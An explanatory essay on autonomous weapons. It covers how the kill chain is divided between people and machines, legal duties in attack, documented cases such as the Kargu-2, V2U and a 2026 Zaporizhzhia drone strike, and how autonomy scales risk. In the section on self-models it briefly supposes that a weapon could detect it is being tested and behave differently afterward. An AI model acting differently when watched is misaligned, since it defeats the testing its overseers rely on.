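# Machine Autonomy, Machine Self-Models and the Risks of Delegating Lethal Decisions

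## How a decision to kill is divided between people and a weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Warships have carried such weapons since about 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a human gunner. More recently, software has taken on other parts of an attack. Some drones can recognise a target through their own cameras and steer to it after they lose radio contact with their pilots. Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets, but people or other systems carry out the attack.

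Every regional command of the American armed forces uses the software company Palantir's Maven system, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). In the first 24 hours of their campaign against Iran in early 2026, American forces hit 1,000 targets, and AI tools managed much of the data, according to *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds, though many staffs worked at once and planners had presumably prepared much of the list beforehand. In April the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that leaves more room for AI in choosing targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026). In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026)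 described software agents that would speed up target selection further. By December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Giving a machine more of a decision to kill may increase the danger, reduce it or change its form. So may giving a machine a model of itself, for instance of its body or abilities, which is a different property from autonomy. The usual safeguard is a person who must approve each attack or who watches and can stop it, and whether this works is also an open question. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 doubted that approval alone keeps people in control, because AI shortens the time in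 which anyone could intervene.

### The steps of an attack

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A person or machine detects a possible target, identifies it, follows it, decides to attack it, attacks it and checks the result. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, sets out this sequence for targets found too late to include in the day's plan. (The Air Force updated the publication in 2026, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026).) Planned attacks involve the same work at a slower pace.

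In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine used quadcopters, small drones with four rotors, to attack airfields deep inside Russia. The operation shows which of these steps a military can hand over to a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes what the operators did and what the drones could do without them.

In the **find** step, after commanders have told the staff what to look for, sensors pick up something that may be worth attacking. Airfields do not move, so people could do this step long before Operation Spiderweb. Finding mobile targets takes a great deal of searching, which decision-support systems help with.

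**Fix.** The staff establish what the object is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it. The Air Force first identifies whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type it is and, where possible, what it intends to do. The Spiderweb drones carried computer vision that could identify targets and rank them by priority. Type is nearly all the staff need to know about a parked aircraft, but whether a person walking along a road is a target may depend entirely on intent, which a camera is much worse at identifying.

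**Track.** Sensors follow the target until the attack. If they lose it, the staff must fix its position again, or even find it again. Each Spiderweb drone could correct its own flight path after losing its pilot's signal.

**Target.** The decision to attack is made in this step. Staff check the proposed attack against the law of war, the rules of engagement (a military's own directives on when its forces may fight) and a list of places that nobody may strike. They estimate the harm to bystanders, choose a suitable weapon and obtain approval. The Air Force warns that this step can take the longest. In Spiderweb, human operators made this decision, selecting the final target groups by hand on their screens.

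In the engage step, Air Force doctrine has staff confirm again that the target is hostile, and the order then goes to the weapon's operator. A Spiderweb drone could finish its flight alone and detonate on impact. When its link to the operator failed, only the drone could make any final check of the target.

**Assess.** Sensors gather evidence of the damage, and commanders decide whether to attack again. A drone that destroys itself in the attack cannot observe the damage, so other sensors and people have to assess it.

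The operators, then, chose the target group, and the drones were capable of doing most of what followed. This does not establish how many drones actually flew the last stretch alone, but that number would not change who had chosen the targets.

An older strike helps show why militaries want to delegate. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003, somebody reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. A B-1 bomber changed course to attack at 2:48, and by 3 o'clock there was a crater, according to the timeline in *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017). Four-fifths of that hour passed before the bomber turned, so most of the time that software can save is before the shot, in finding and identifying the target and deciding whether to attack. The case also undermines the assumption that human decisions provide a reliable baseline, since people ran this process and Hussein survived, to be captured by American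 soldiers that December.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on the subject sort weapons by a person's place in this sequence. A weapon with a human in the loop engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected. One example is the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, which is a drone that waits in the air for a target and destroys itself when it hits. Operators largely piloted its earlier versions and gave up control only for the final dive, though the munition could keep pursuing a chosen target if the connection broke. "Fire and forget" missiles belong in the same category. A person in the loop has therefore chosen the target but may not be able to call the weapon back.

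The operator's choice of target has to be fairly specific. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs American weapons of this sort, allows the operator to select a group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad. By this test, Spiderweb looks like an in-the-loop attack, because the operators picked the groups.

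With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected American warships since 1980, works this way. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, fires and checks for a kill on its own. This covers the whole kill chain, but only for a narrow class of targets such as incoming missiles and fast aircraft. At its top rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, the gun would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about twenty seconds, so the crew member supervising it would have no longer than that to interrupt a continuous burst.

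When a human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and nobody can intervene. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target but never see the particular radar. According to Ukrainian intelligence, a Russian munition called the V2U has a much broader ability and can use AI to pick its own targets where jamming has cut off radio control. That claim comes from Russia's opponent in a war, so it deserves some caution.

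Sources disagree about what "semi-autonomous" means. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, applies the term to weapons with a human on the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the American Congress, applies it to weapons with a human in the loop, as the Pentagon does. The second usage is better because it draws the line at whether a person chooses the targets. Under that usage, the Phalanx and the Harpy are both autonomous weapons, and they differ in whether anyone can intervene.

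These categories describe how a military uses a weapon as much as what the weapon can do. For example, some drones that could carry out a whole attack alone reportedly wait for an operator's consent. The categories also leave out everything that happens before the weapon is involved. An officer who selects a target from a list drawn up by software is in the loop by any of these definitions, even though a machine found the target and perhaps identified it too.

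### What the law requires of an attacker

Whoever or whatever carries out the steps, the law of war imposes three rules on the attack.

Under the principle of distinction, attackers may direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives, never against civilians or civilian objects. Whether a person or object is a lawful target depends on the circumstances. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting and regains it afterwards. A building or bridge becomes a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A bridge can therefore stop being a lawful target without any change that a camera could detect.

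Under the principle of distinction, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption protects objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. This rule is awkward to apply in software because an image classifier typically gives a score, and the law sets no number at which doubt begins. A person has to choose the score below which the weapon will not fire, probably months before the attack and without knowing who will be in front of the sensor.

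Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no standard formula for weighing one against the other. The advantage depends on the commander's plan, which a weapon's sensors cannot observe, so either a person makes the comparison before launch or somebody builds a rough substitute for it into the machine.

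Precautions are duties to take care that apply throughout an attack. Planners must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must warn civilians in advance unless circumstances rule it out. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

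That last duty is hard to reconcile with delegation, because a person who has launched a weapon and cannot reach it cannot cancel the attack, whatever becomes apparent in the meantime. This is already true of an artillery shell, but a shell lands within a minute or so, while a loitering munition may search for hours as people move in and out of the area below. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, presented at a Red Cross conference, Conroy (2024) concluded that commanders must know enough about how a weapon works to answer for what it does after it has passed beyond their reach. Spiderweb was an easy case because its targets were military aircraft on military airfields, where the drones had little need to tell military targets from civilian ones. Over a town, the same drones would have to rely far more on their own computer vision.

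### What can go wrong

The most obvious danger is that an attack kills people whom the law protects, or kills more of them than the military advantage could justify. Some of these deaths result from what the Department of Defense calls unintended engagements, the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The department's list of causes includes human error, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen situations, as well as software failures. But a weapon can also work perfectly and kill the wrong people because its users chose badly. Conroy argued that this was true of some of the most shocking harms to civilians in which AI played a part in recent conflicts. People in the loop had planned them, and the software followed their instructions exactly.

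Unintended escalation between states can start or widen a war that no government decided on. Suppose an autonomous gun on a patrol boat fires on a foreign aircraft during a tense week, and the other side believes the boat's government ordered the shot. The shot could lead to war even if it killed few people and nobody broke the law of war.

Another danger is that nobody can be held responsible for a death, which writers call a responsibility gap. *Warfare* gives the legal argument that a machine has no guilty mind for a court to punish, and that it may seem unfair to blame an operator for an act the operator could not predict. The reply is that a person still chose to switch the weapon on. Reducing one of these dangers need not reduce the others. For example, a weapon could kill fewer bystanders than soldiers would and still leave the families of the dead with nobody to hold to account.

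### Machines that model themselves

A self-model is a machine's internal representation of itself, which it uses to predict or choose its own behaviour. It may cover the machine's body, what the machine can do reliably, or its situation, including whether somebody is testing it.

Whether a weapon has a self-model does not determine who selects its targets. A Harpy can home in on a radar without any representation of itself, so a weapon can be fully autonomous and have no self-model. Conversely, a drone could track damage to its own rotors and adjust its flight while a person picked every target. Conroy separated three fears that are often confused in debates about these weapons: a machine with its own ideas about whom to harm, the absence of a human from the decision, and a machine with too little information to decide well. Autonomy bears directly on the second fear. A self-model bears on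 the other two and could reduce or increase the risk. It might let a weapon hold fire when a situation exceeds its abilities, but it might also let a weapon detect that it is being tested and behave differently afterward.

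## When a weapon counts as autonomous

Under the American definitions, an autonomous weapon system "can" select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous one is "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected (both quoted in Sari (2026), *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). A drone that can pick its own targets, but whose users mean it to wait for orders, therefore fits both definitions.

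The term "autonomy" conflates three facts about a weapon. Capacity is what its hardware and software can do unaided. Permission is what the people who field it let it do, through orders, procedures or software settings. Scope is how long it acts alone, how far it travels and what class of target it may attack.

### What a weapon can do and what it may do

The Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril, shows that a weapon can be capable of much more autonomy than it is permitted to use. When Anduril introduced the armed versions, it claimed that the Altius had already demonstrated target recognition and autonomous coordinated strikes, according to Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that once an Altius has found a possible target, an operator still has to decide whether to attack,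 according to Just Security. EX2 described an American exercise that year which fits his account. Software sent two Altius drones to search for an air-defence site, and a soldier then marked the site as hostile and authorised the strike.

These accounts come from Anduril or from a demonstration it took part in. They are good evidence of how Anduril wants buyers to use the drone, but weaker evidence of how soldiers would use it under fire. Janes reported that Britain has announced a package of both armed versions for Ukraine, so the difference between intended and actual use may matter.

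A software setting can determine whether a drone needs permission to engage. Anduril's control software, Lattice, lets mission planners draw a boundary for drones to patrol and require them to request permission before engaging, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek*. If planners can switch that requirement on, they can presumably leave it off, and an outside observer would see the same aircraft either way. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that militaries write rules for equipment, buy it and maintain it on the assumption that it won't change, but a software update a week later can give it abilities that nobody considered when writing the rules.

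A military should classify a weapon by both its capacity and the permission it has, using capacity to decide how thoroughly to test the weapon and permission to describe what happened in an attack. Capacity is easier to test and harder to change quickly, but it is a poor description of any particular attack. A drone that waits for a soldier's consent has not selected its target, even if it was capable of doing so.

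### How long, how far and against what

The Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting drone, is both able and permitted to attack without human confirmation. Its maker has called it "an autonomous weapon for all weather". Once in the air, it compares the radar emissions it detects with a library of hostile signatures and attacks any match. It can wait up to nine hours, because crews often switch their radars off to avoid such weapons, according to an article that Rešlová reproduced in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a Red Cross teaching case.

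The same article objects that a definition loose enough to include the Harpy would also make a landmine a killer robot. Sari replies that a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off, while a Harpy compares possible targets with a profile. That is mostly right, although an anti-tank mine that does not go off under a person's weight arguably applies a crude profile too.

A better reason not to be alarmed by the Harpy is that it attacks only a narrow class of targets. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted in the article, pointed out that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A weapon that uses image-recognition software might well mistake the same child for a soldier. That weapon would be far more dangerous than the Harpy, even though the American definition would classify them the same way.

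A more sophisticated weapon also doesn't necessarily act alone for longer. Anduril lists its larger armed Altius at 75 minutes of flight and a range of 100 miles, according to ASDNews' *ALTIUS-700M Hits All Targets in Successful Test* (2024), and it lists the smaller one at more than four hours of flight. The Harpy, designed in the 1980s, can act alone for longer than either.

In 2021 the Red Cross observed that militaries mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for limited periods, in areas without civilians and under close supervision. It proposed binding rules to keep their use within those limits, and a ban on any autonomous weapon that targets people. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* similarly proposes that commanders tie the level of autonomy to what testers have certified a weapon can do, and to particular areas for limited times. Neither proposal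 requires a general definition of "autonomous", which is a considerable advantage.

### The Kargu-2 and the V2U

The dispute in Libya has been over facts. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described a 2020 offensive near Tripoli in which government forces pursued retreating troops and supply convoys with armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive to its target. According to the panel, these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

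STM, the maker, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously. Its chief executive said that an operator has to press a button, according to EurAsian Times. But Aviation Week's *UN* pointed out that STM's own website described an autonomous mode in which software identifies the target. It added that the panel's claim rested on a single confidential source. The website and the denial could both be accurate if the mode existed and operators in Libya left it off. The panel's "or" also leaves open which weapon hit whom. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the report does not say for certain that such systems killed anyone.

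So the Kargu-2 could probably operate autonomously, according to its maker's description, but nobody has shown that its operators let it. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 looks the same from outside whether or not it is operating autonomously. The UN panel's list of weapons sent to the government side in breach of the arms embargo also includes a Harpy. The Harpy meets the definition whatever its operators decided.

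The V2U, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to three kilograms, has left more physical evidence because Ukrainians have recovered and examined several. The claim that it picks its own targets comes from Ukrainian military intelligence, which called this its key feature in a statement quoted by Hubina (2025) in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*. Operators could also fly the early drones by hand over a mobile connection that used a Ukrainian SIM card, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

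That link later disappeared. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by CSIS, a research institute in Washington, V2Us that Ukrainians intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems, while those from October and November had no means of communication. Nobody could have called the later drones back, but this alone does not prove that they selected targets, because a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates may have no operator either. The argument that they did rests on their other components, a small Nvidia computer and, reportedly, YOLOv5, a widely available neural network that finds objects in images. Even so, Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* judged it unclear what the developers had trained the drone to attack.

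CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled together and then attacked. CSIS takes this as a sign that the drones decided as a group. But drones intercepted in the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have sent the seven there.

### The formation that scatters

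The drones in Operation Spiderweb do not count as autonomous under the American definition, because operators had chosen the target groups. The drones could do much of what the V2U reportedly can, and software may have chosen which aircraft in a group each drone hit, but the definition allows that in a weapon that isn't autonomous. Choosing the groups in advance worked because the bombers were parked and would still be there when the drones arrived.

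Just Security describes a harder case, in which the targets can move. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones with the commander's approval to attack that formation. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to take cover, and the drones begin searching for them one at a time.

At launch, a person had clearly selected the target, because the Pentagon allows an operator to choose one formation of tanks as a target group. If the tanks had stayed together, the drones could have divided them up among themselves with no further human choice, and the weapon would still have been semi-autonomous.

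The commander is still the one who selected the targets if something has tracked each tank since he approved it, such as a surveillance drone that sends the tank's position to the swarm. A tank that the swarm finds under a tree is then one that the commander chose, however far it has driven.

If nothing has followed the tanks, then after twenty minutes of driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour they could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, a search area of about 300 square kilometres. That area may also contain another enemy unit's tanks, a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, or a tank of the same model driven by the attacker's own side. If the drones choose targets by appearance, they will attack any of these. The commander ordered an attack on "that formation", but the swarm is now carrying out something closer to "any tank of this type around here", which is too broad to count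 as an operator's selection.

Human selection therefore ended when the sensors lost the tanks. The scattering made this likely, but a formation that stayed together and drove out of sight for an hour would raise the same doubt. The drones went from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons at that moment, although nothing inside them changed, and the people who launched them may not have known.

Limiting the search area would reduce the number of wrong tanks the weapon could pick, but the commander still would not be the one who picked among those that remain. The latest diplomatic text, a June 2026 draft from the UN's expert group on these weapons, does not resolve the case either. According to Sari, it excludes any system whose users determine "the specific target or group of targets", but the dispute is over whether a scattered formation is still a group. Sari's own reading of the law of war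 is more helpful because it applies the duty to verify a target to the actual object under attack. Even if the commander verified the formation before launch, that duty is not met until somebody or something has identified the particular tank being attacked.

The argument has practical consequences even though an enemy tank is nearly always a lawful target. Tanks that scatter for cover head for trees and buildings, where there may be people, but the commander estimated the harm to bystanders for a formation in the open. A squad of infantry that scatters into a village raises a further problem, because appearance is a much worse guide to who is a soldier than to what is a tank.

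The brigade could settle this in advance by programming the swarm to call off the attack, or to ask for new approval, once it loses track of the tanks. But the enemy could then defeat the attack by scattering and jamming the radio link, so commanders will be under pressure to let the swarm keep searching.

### Whether targeting software is a weapon

In the tank case, the drones chose their own targets. A military could instead have software on the ground assign targets to hundreds of simple drones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such software should count as the weapon system. The American definition concerns what a system does, and software that fuses sensor reports, picks a target and orders a drone to strike selects and engages targets in the same sense as a Harpy. If the Pentagon looks only at the drones, the software that makes the decision escapes the testing and accountability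 that the rules exist to provide.

Sari argues against counting decision-support software as a weapon. States' manuals overwhelmingly define a weapon by its power to kill, injure, damage or destroy. Decision-support software produces assessments and recommendations, and a human makes at least one decision between that output and any explosion. Even by CSIS's account, humans still make such decisions in Ukraine's war. A typical mission by one small attack drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage, and battlefield software such as Ukraine's Delta helps them coordinate.

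The two sides differ less than they appear to. Sari accepts that a weapon system includes the sensors, computers and communications that a weapon directly needs, and that these parts may select the targets. So he too would count software as part of an autonomous weapon system if it ordered a drone to strike without a person's approval. Sari lists Lattice, for example, as decision support, which is fair while soldiers must approve each attack. If planners removed that requirement, the same program would select the targets.

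CSIS goes too far in proposing a definition that covers any software agent in a military "whose actions can lead to a kill". A program that labels video for analysts could meet that description, and perhaps so could one that routes ammunition. Rules for weapons would suit neither, and governments can require tests of targeting software without calling it a weapon. The stronger worry is that the human decision between the software's output and the kill may become no more than a click. That is a reason to examine the person's role closely, and redefining the software would not fix that role.

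The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* adds a category beyond weapons with a human out of the loop. A machine in this category has "a loop of its own", meaning that it would select and engage targets and also have something akin to moral agency. According to the entry, no such machine exists, and even artificial general intelligence might not qualify. The entry treats a sentry gun that fires at anything moving as a tool that somebody switched on, and so as an ordinary out-of-the-loop weapon.

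Unlike the other categories, which concern who picks the target, this one concerns what sort of thing the machine is. The entry's suggested signs, reasoning about the merits of an action or seeming to show free will, are also weak evidence, since a chatbot can already argue about the merits of an action. The category is still useful because news reports often call weapons such as the V2U "fully autonomous", and readers may picture a machine with purposes of its own when the phrase means only that nobody approved the final target.

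### Autonomous weapons in use by late 2026

Nobody seriously disputes that militaries have for decades used weapons that select and engage missiles or radars. The open question is whether they have also used drones that pick ground targets with AI.

The best-documented case is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* investigation. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap foam-and-plywood aircraft, and flew in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas. The computer in the drone that struck was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its stored terrain images and code. They said the code showed which kinds of target it had learned to recognise.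 Reporters saw two wrecked drones of this type, but the article did not show the one that killed the three people.

The earlier version of the Molniya needed an operator to choose the target. Its software then followed a moving, high-contrast object and could not distinguish a tank from a tractor, according to CSIS. The addition of a computer costing a few hundred dollars appears to have changed this.

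It is less clear than the headlines suggest whether the attack meets the official definition. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator chose the petrol station and that the drone then searched it for something to hit, such as a propane tank. If the station was the target, a person selected it and the software only refined the point of impact, as many guided missiles do. The machine selected the target only if the target was the tank. The drone also missed. According to The Insider, it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby, so the evidence does not show that software picked out the three people who died. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts think these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop, but CSIS mentions civilian casualties from the V2U.

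Ukraine may have been the first country to use offensive weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that in mid-2024 ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their communications, searched for targets in a "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers. Kyiv has not confirmed this, according to Small Wars Journal, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the claim being believed. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. Just Security found no reports that the United States had fielded such weapons, and no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

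Experts have disagreed about much the same evidence. In March 2026 the drone specialist Federico Borsari said in Rudaw's *AI still not making kill decisions in drone warfare* that people still made the decision to engage. CSIS's study of Russian drones concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous one. *Defining Autonomy*, also from CSIS, states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. "End-to-end" may be a stricter standard, since it includes planning the route and choosing how to strike, but the paper does not explain the difference.

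Russia has therefore probably used drones that pick at least their final aim point, though almost all the evidence comes from its enemy. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a drone without a data link sends back no video, leaves no operator's log and usually destroys itself. Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode and investigators could read the computer, but Russia could prevent that next time by encrypting it.

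## How greater autonomy changes the risk

A military that gives its weapons more autonomy may attack more wrong targets even if the new weapons make fewer mistakes per attack. The expected number of wrongful attacks, E, depends on the number of attacks (N), the machine's error rate (p) and the share of its errors that a person catches in time (c):

E = N × p × (1 − c)

Suppose a military carries out 1,000 attacks using software that picks the wrong target 2% of the time, and people catch 60% of the errors. The software makes 20 errors, people stop 12 of them, and 8 wrongful attacks go ahead. The military then buys software that errs half as often, stops checking its choices and carries out 10,000 attacks. The new software makes 100 errors and nobody stops any of them, so there are more than twelve times as many wrongful attacks even though the software is more accurate.

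Most of the increase comes from the larger number of attacks, but removing the human checks also raised the share that are wrongful. For every 1,000 attacks, the better software without checks produces 10 wrongful ones, compared with 8 from the worse software with checks. To keep the total at 8 over 10,000 unchecked attacks, the software would have to err in no more than 0.08% of them, 25 times less often than the original software.

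The formula is a simplification. It counts attacks rather than deaths, and it leaves out wrongful attacks that people order themselves. Its terms also affect each other, since people who must check ten times as many attacks will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. But it shows why a machine that errs less often won't necessarily do less harm.

### Longer searches and unfamiliar surroundings

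A weapon's error rate depends on how people use it as well as on its software. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two radar-hunting weapons. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for hours. If the same fault made both weapons identify friendly or civilian objects as enemy radars, the HARM could hit only an object in the small area it scans. The Harpy would pass many more such objects and might attack any of them.

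Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon's software mistakes one harmless object in a thousand for a target. If the weapon examines one harmless object before it finds a real target, it has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong thing. With the same software, that chance rises to nearly 5% if it examines fifty. This is the most direct way that autonomy itself, rather than bad software, adds risk.

A weapon's error rate also depends on where it is used. Suppose that a weapon errs in 1% of attacks in places like those where its makers trained and tested it, and in 20% of attacks anywhere else. If one attack in ten happens somewhere else, the overall rate is 2.9%, almost three times what the tests showed. An enemy will try to raise that share. Scharre lists false signals and what he calls behavioural hacking, working out how a machine reacts and then exploiting it. For example, an enemy who knows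 what the software looks for can build decoys that match it.

People cannot easily predict which sights will fool a machine. Scharre cites an experiment with image-recognition software that generally identified objects about as well as people do, but labelled some patterns of wavy lines as animals with more than 99.6% confidence. Such software has improved a great deal since then, but a commander still has to guess where it will fail, and it may fail where no soldier would.

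Rare errors have added up in practice with the Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed everyone aboard. On 24 March the software mistook a British Tornado for a radar-hunting missile, the system for recognising friendly aircraft failed, and an operator approved the shot. On 2 April a battery detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. An operator switched the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that it would then fire by itself, and its missile hit an American F/A-18.

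These were two of the Patriot's eleven engagements in the war, or 18%. But the coalition flew 41,000 sorties while 60 Patriot batteries were deployed, which by the Pentagon's estimate created millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. A test that counted errors per aircraft observed would therefore have made the Patriot look almost faultless.

CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from an American defence research organisation, concluded that the commonly discussed dangers add little to the risk of civilian deaths or friendly fire, because a weapon is only one part of a larger process for using force. This is a fair point, since planners who study an area beforehand and limit the weapon to an hour there can keep most harmless objects out of its path. This lowers p, which a long search raises. But the conclusion holds only for militaries that follow such a process,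 and the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia suggests that some will not.

### Scale and shared faults

Autonomy also removes a limit on the number of attacks. Even a small attack drone usually needs a crew of several people, and it is harder to train people than to build drones. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites an estimate that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, and reports that its president wanted a million more built in 2024. If drones needed no operator after launch, a few people could send out hundreds, and radio jamming would stop fewer of them.

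A single faulty weapon can do only limited damage. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out that a physical weapon beyond human control still needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They compare one such machine to an industrial accident and consider software that attacks computer networks far more dangerous, because it can copy itself.

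Scharre would agree about the single weapon, but his main concern was fleets. He defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it could do before somebody corrects it. A faulty Harpy can destroy at most one wrong target, but a faulty reusable drone could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. He argued that because identical weapons run identical software, militaries should add up the damage potential of every copy in use at the same time.

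In engineering, a common-mode failure occurs when one fault makes many copies of a system fail together. If 100 weapons each make one attack a day with a 2% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the fleet will average two wrongful attacks a day. It will make none on some days and four or five on others, but ten or more in one day only about once in eighty years.

If the weapons instead had no independent errors but shared one fault that made all 100 attack wrongly on one day in fifty, the average would still be two wrongful attacks a day and E would be unchanged. But the fleet would make no errors on most days and 100 on the day the fault appeared. A hundred wrongful attacks in one day are far worse than the same number spread over seven weeks, because they could destroy a friendly brigade or convince another state that a massacre was deliberate.

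The shared fault is also harder to find in advance. If errors are independent, a one-day trial of all 100 weapons has an 87% chance of revealing at least one error. With the shared fault, a thirty-day trial would be more likely than not to reveal none, and the testers might wrongly report that the weapon has no faults.

Something similar has happened to aircraft with pilots on board. When eight American F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as the aircraft crossed the International Date Line. The crossing was predictable, but testers had not discovered what the software would do there. Backups do not help if they share a weakness. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami disabled twelve of the thirteen backup generators.

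Scharre thought that human variety protects armies against failures of this kind, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is mostly right, but it overstates the contrast. Soldiers who receive the same false intelligence or the same unlawful order may all go wrong together. A military could also vary its machines by buying software from several makers, though this would require more testing and more complicated maintenance. But an enemy who finds a flaw in one drone has found it in every copy, and could not gain the same advantage over an army by deceiving one soldier.

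### Speed and flash war

A wrongful attack may provoke a response, and machines may respond before anyone understands the first attack. Scharre called the result a "flash war", by analogy with a stock-market "flash crash". On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Regulators found that one automated program had sold in twenty minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had then reacted to the sale and driven prices down. Researchers disputed how much that program contributed, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The accounts agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

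A flash war might start when two states in a crisis have each sent out autonomous weapons with instructions to return fire. One weapon mistakes a harmless movement for an attack and shoots. The other side's weapons shoot back, as intended, and the first side's weapons are now under real attack. Only the first shot was a malfunction, but by the time the generals have a report, their forces are in a battle that neither government ordered.

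Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that stock exchanges now suspend trading automatically when prices move too fast, but battlefields have no such circuit breakers. Militaries could build their own, for instance by having a weapon fire once and then wait for orders. But the side whose weapons pause may lose the exchange of fire, so both sides have a reason not to pause. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre described how competition pushes each side to go faster to keep up.

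Scharre illustrates what a person can contribute with the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty on 26 September 1983. A new warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles, and his instructions were to report an attack. Petrov thought that a real first strike would involve many more than five missiles, so he reported a malfunction instead. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. A machine in his position would have done what it was programmed to do. But this is a single case, and another officer might well have followed the instructions. Petrov also had minutes to think, and people supervising machines that are exchanging fire may have much less time.

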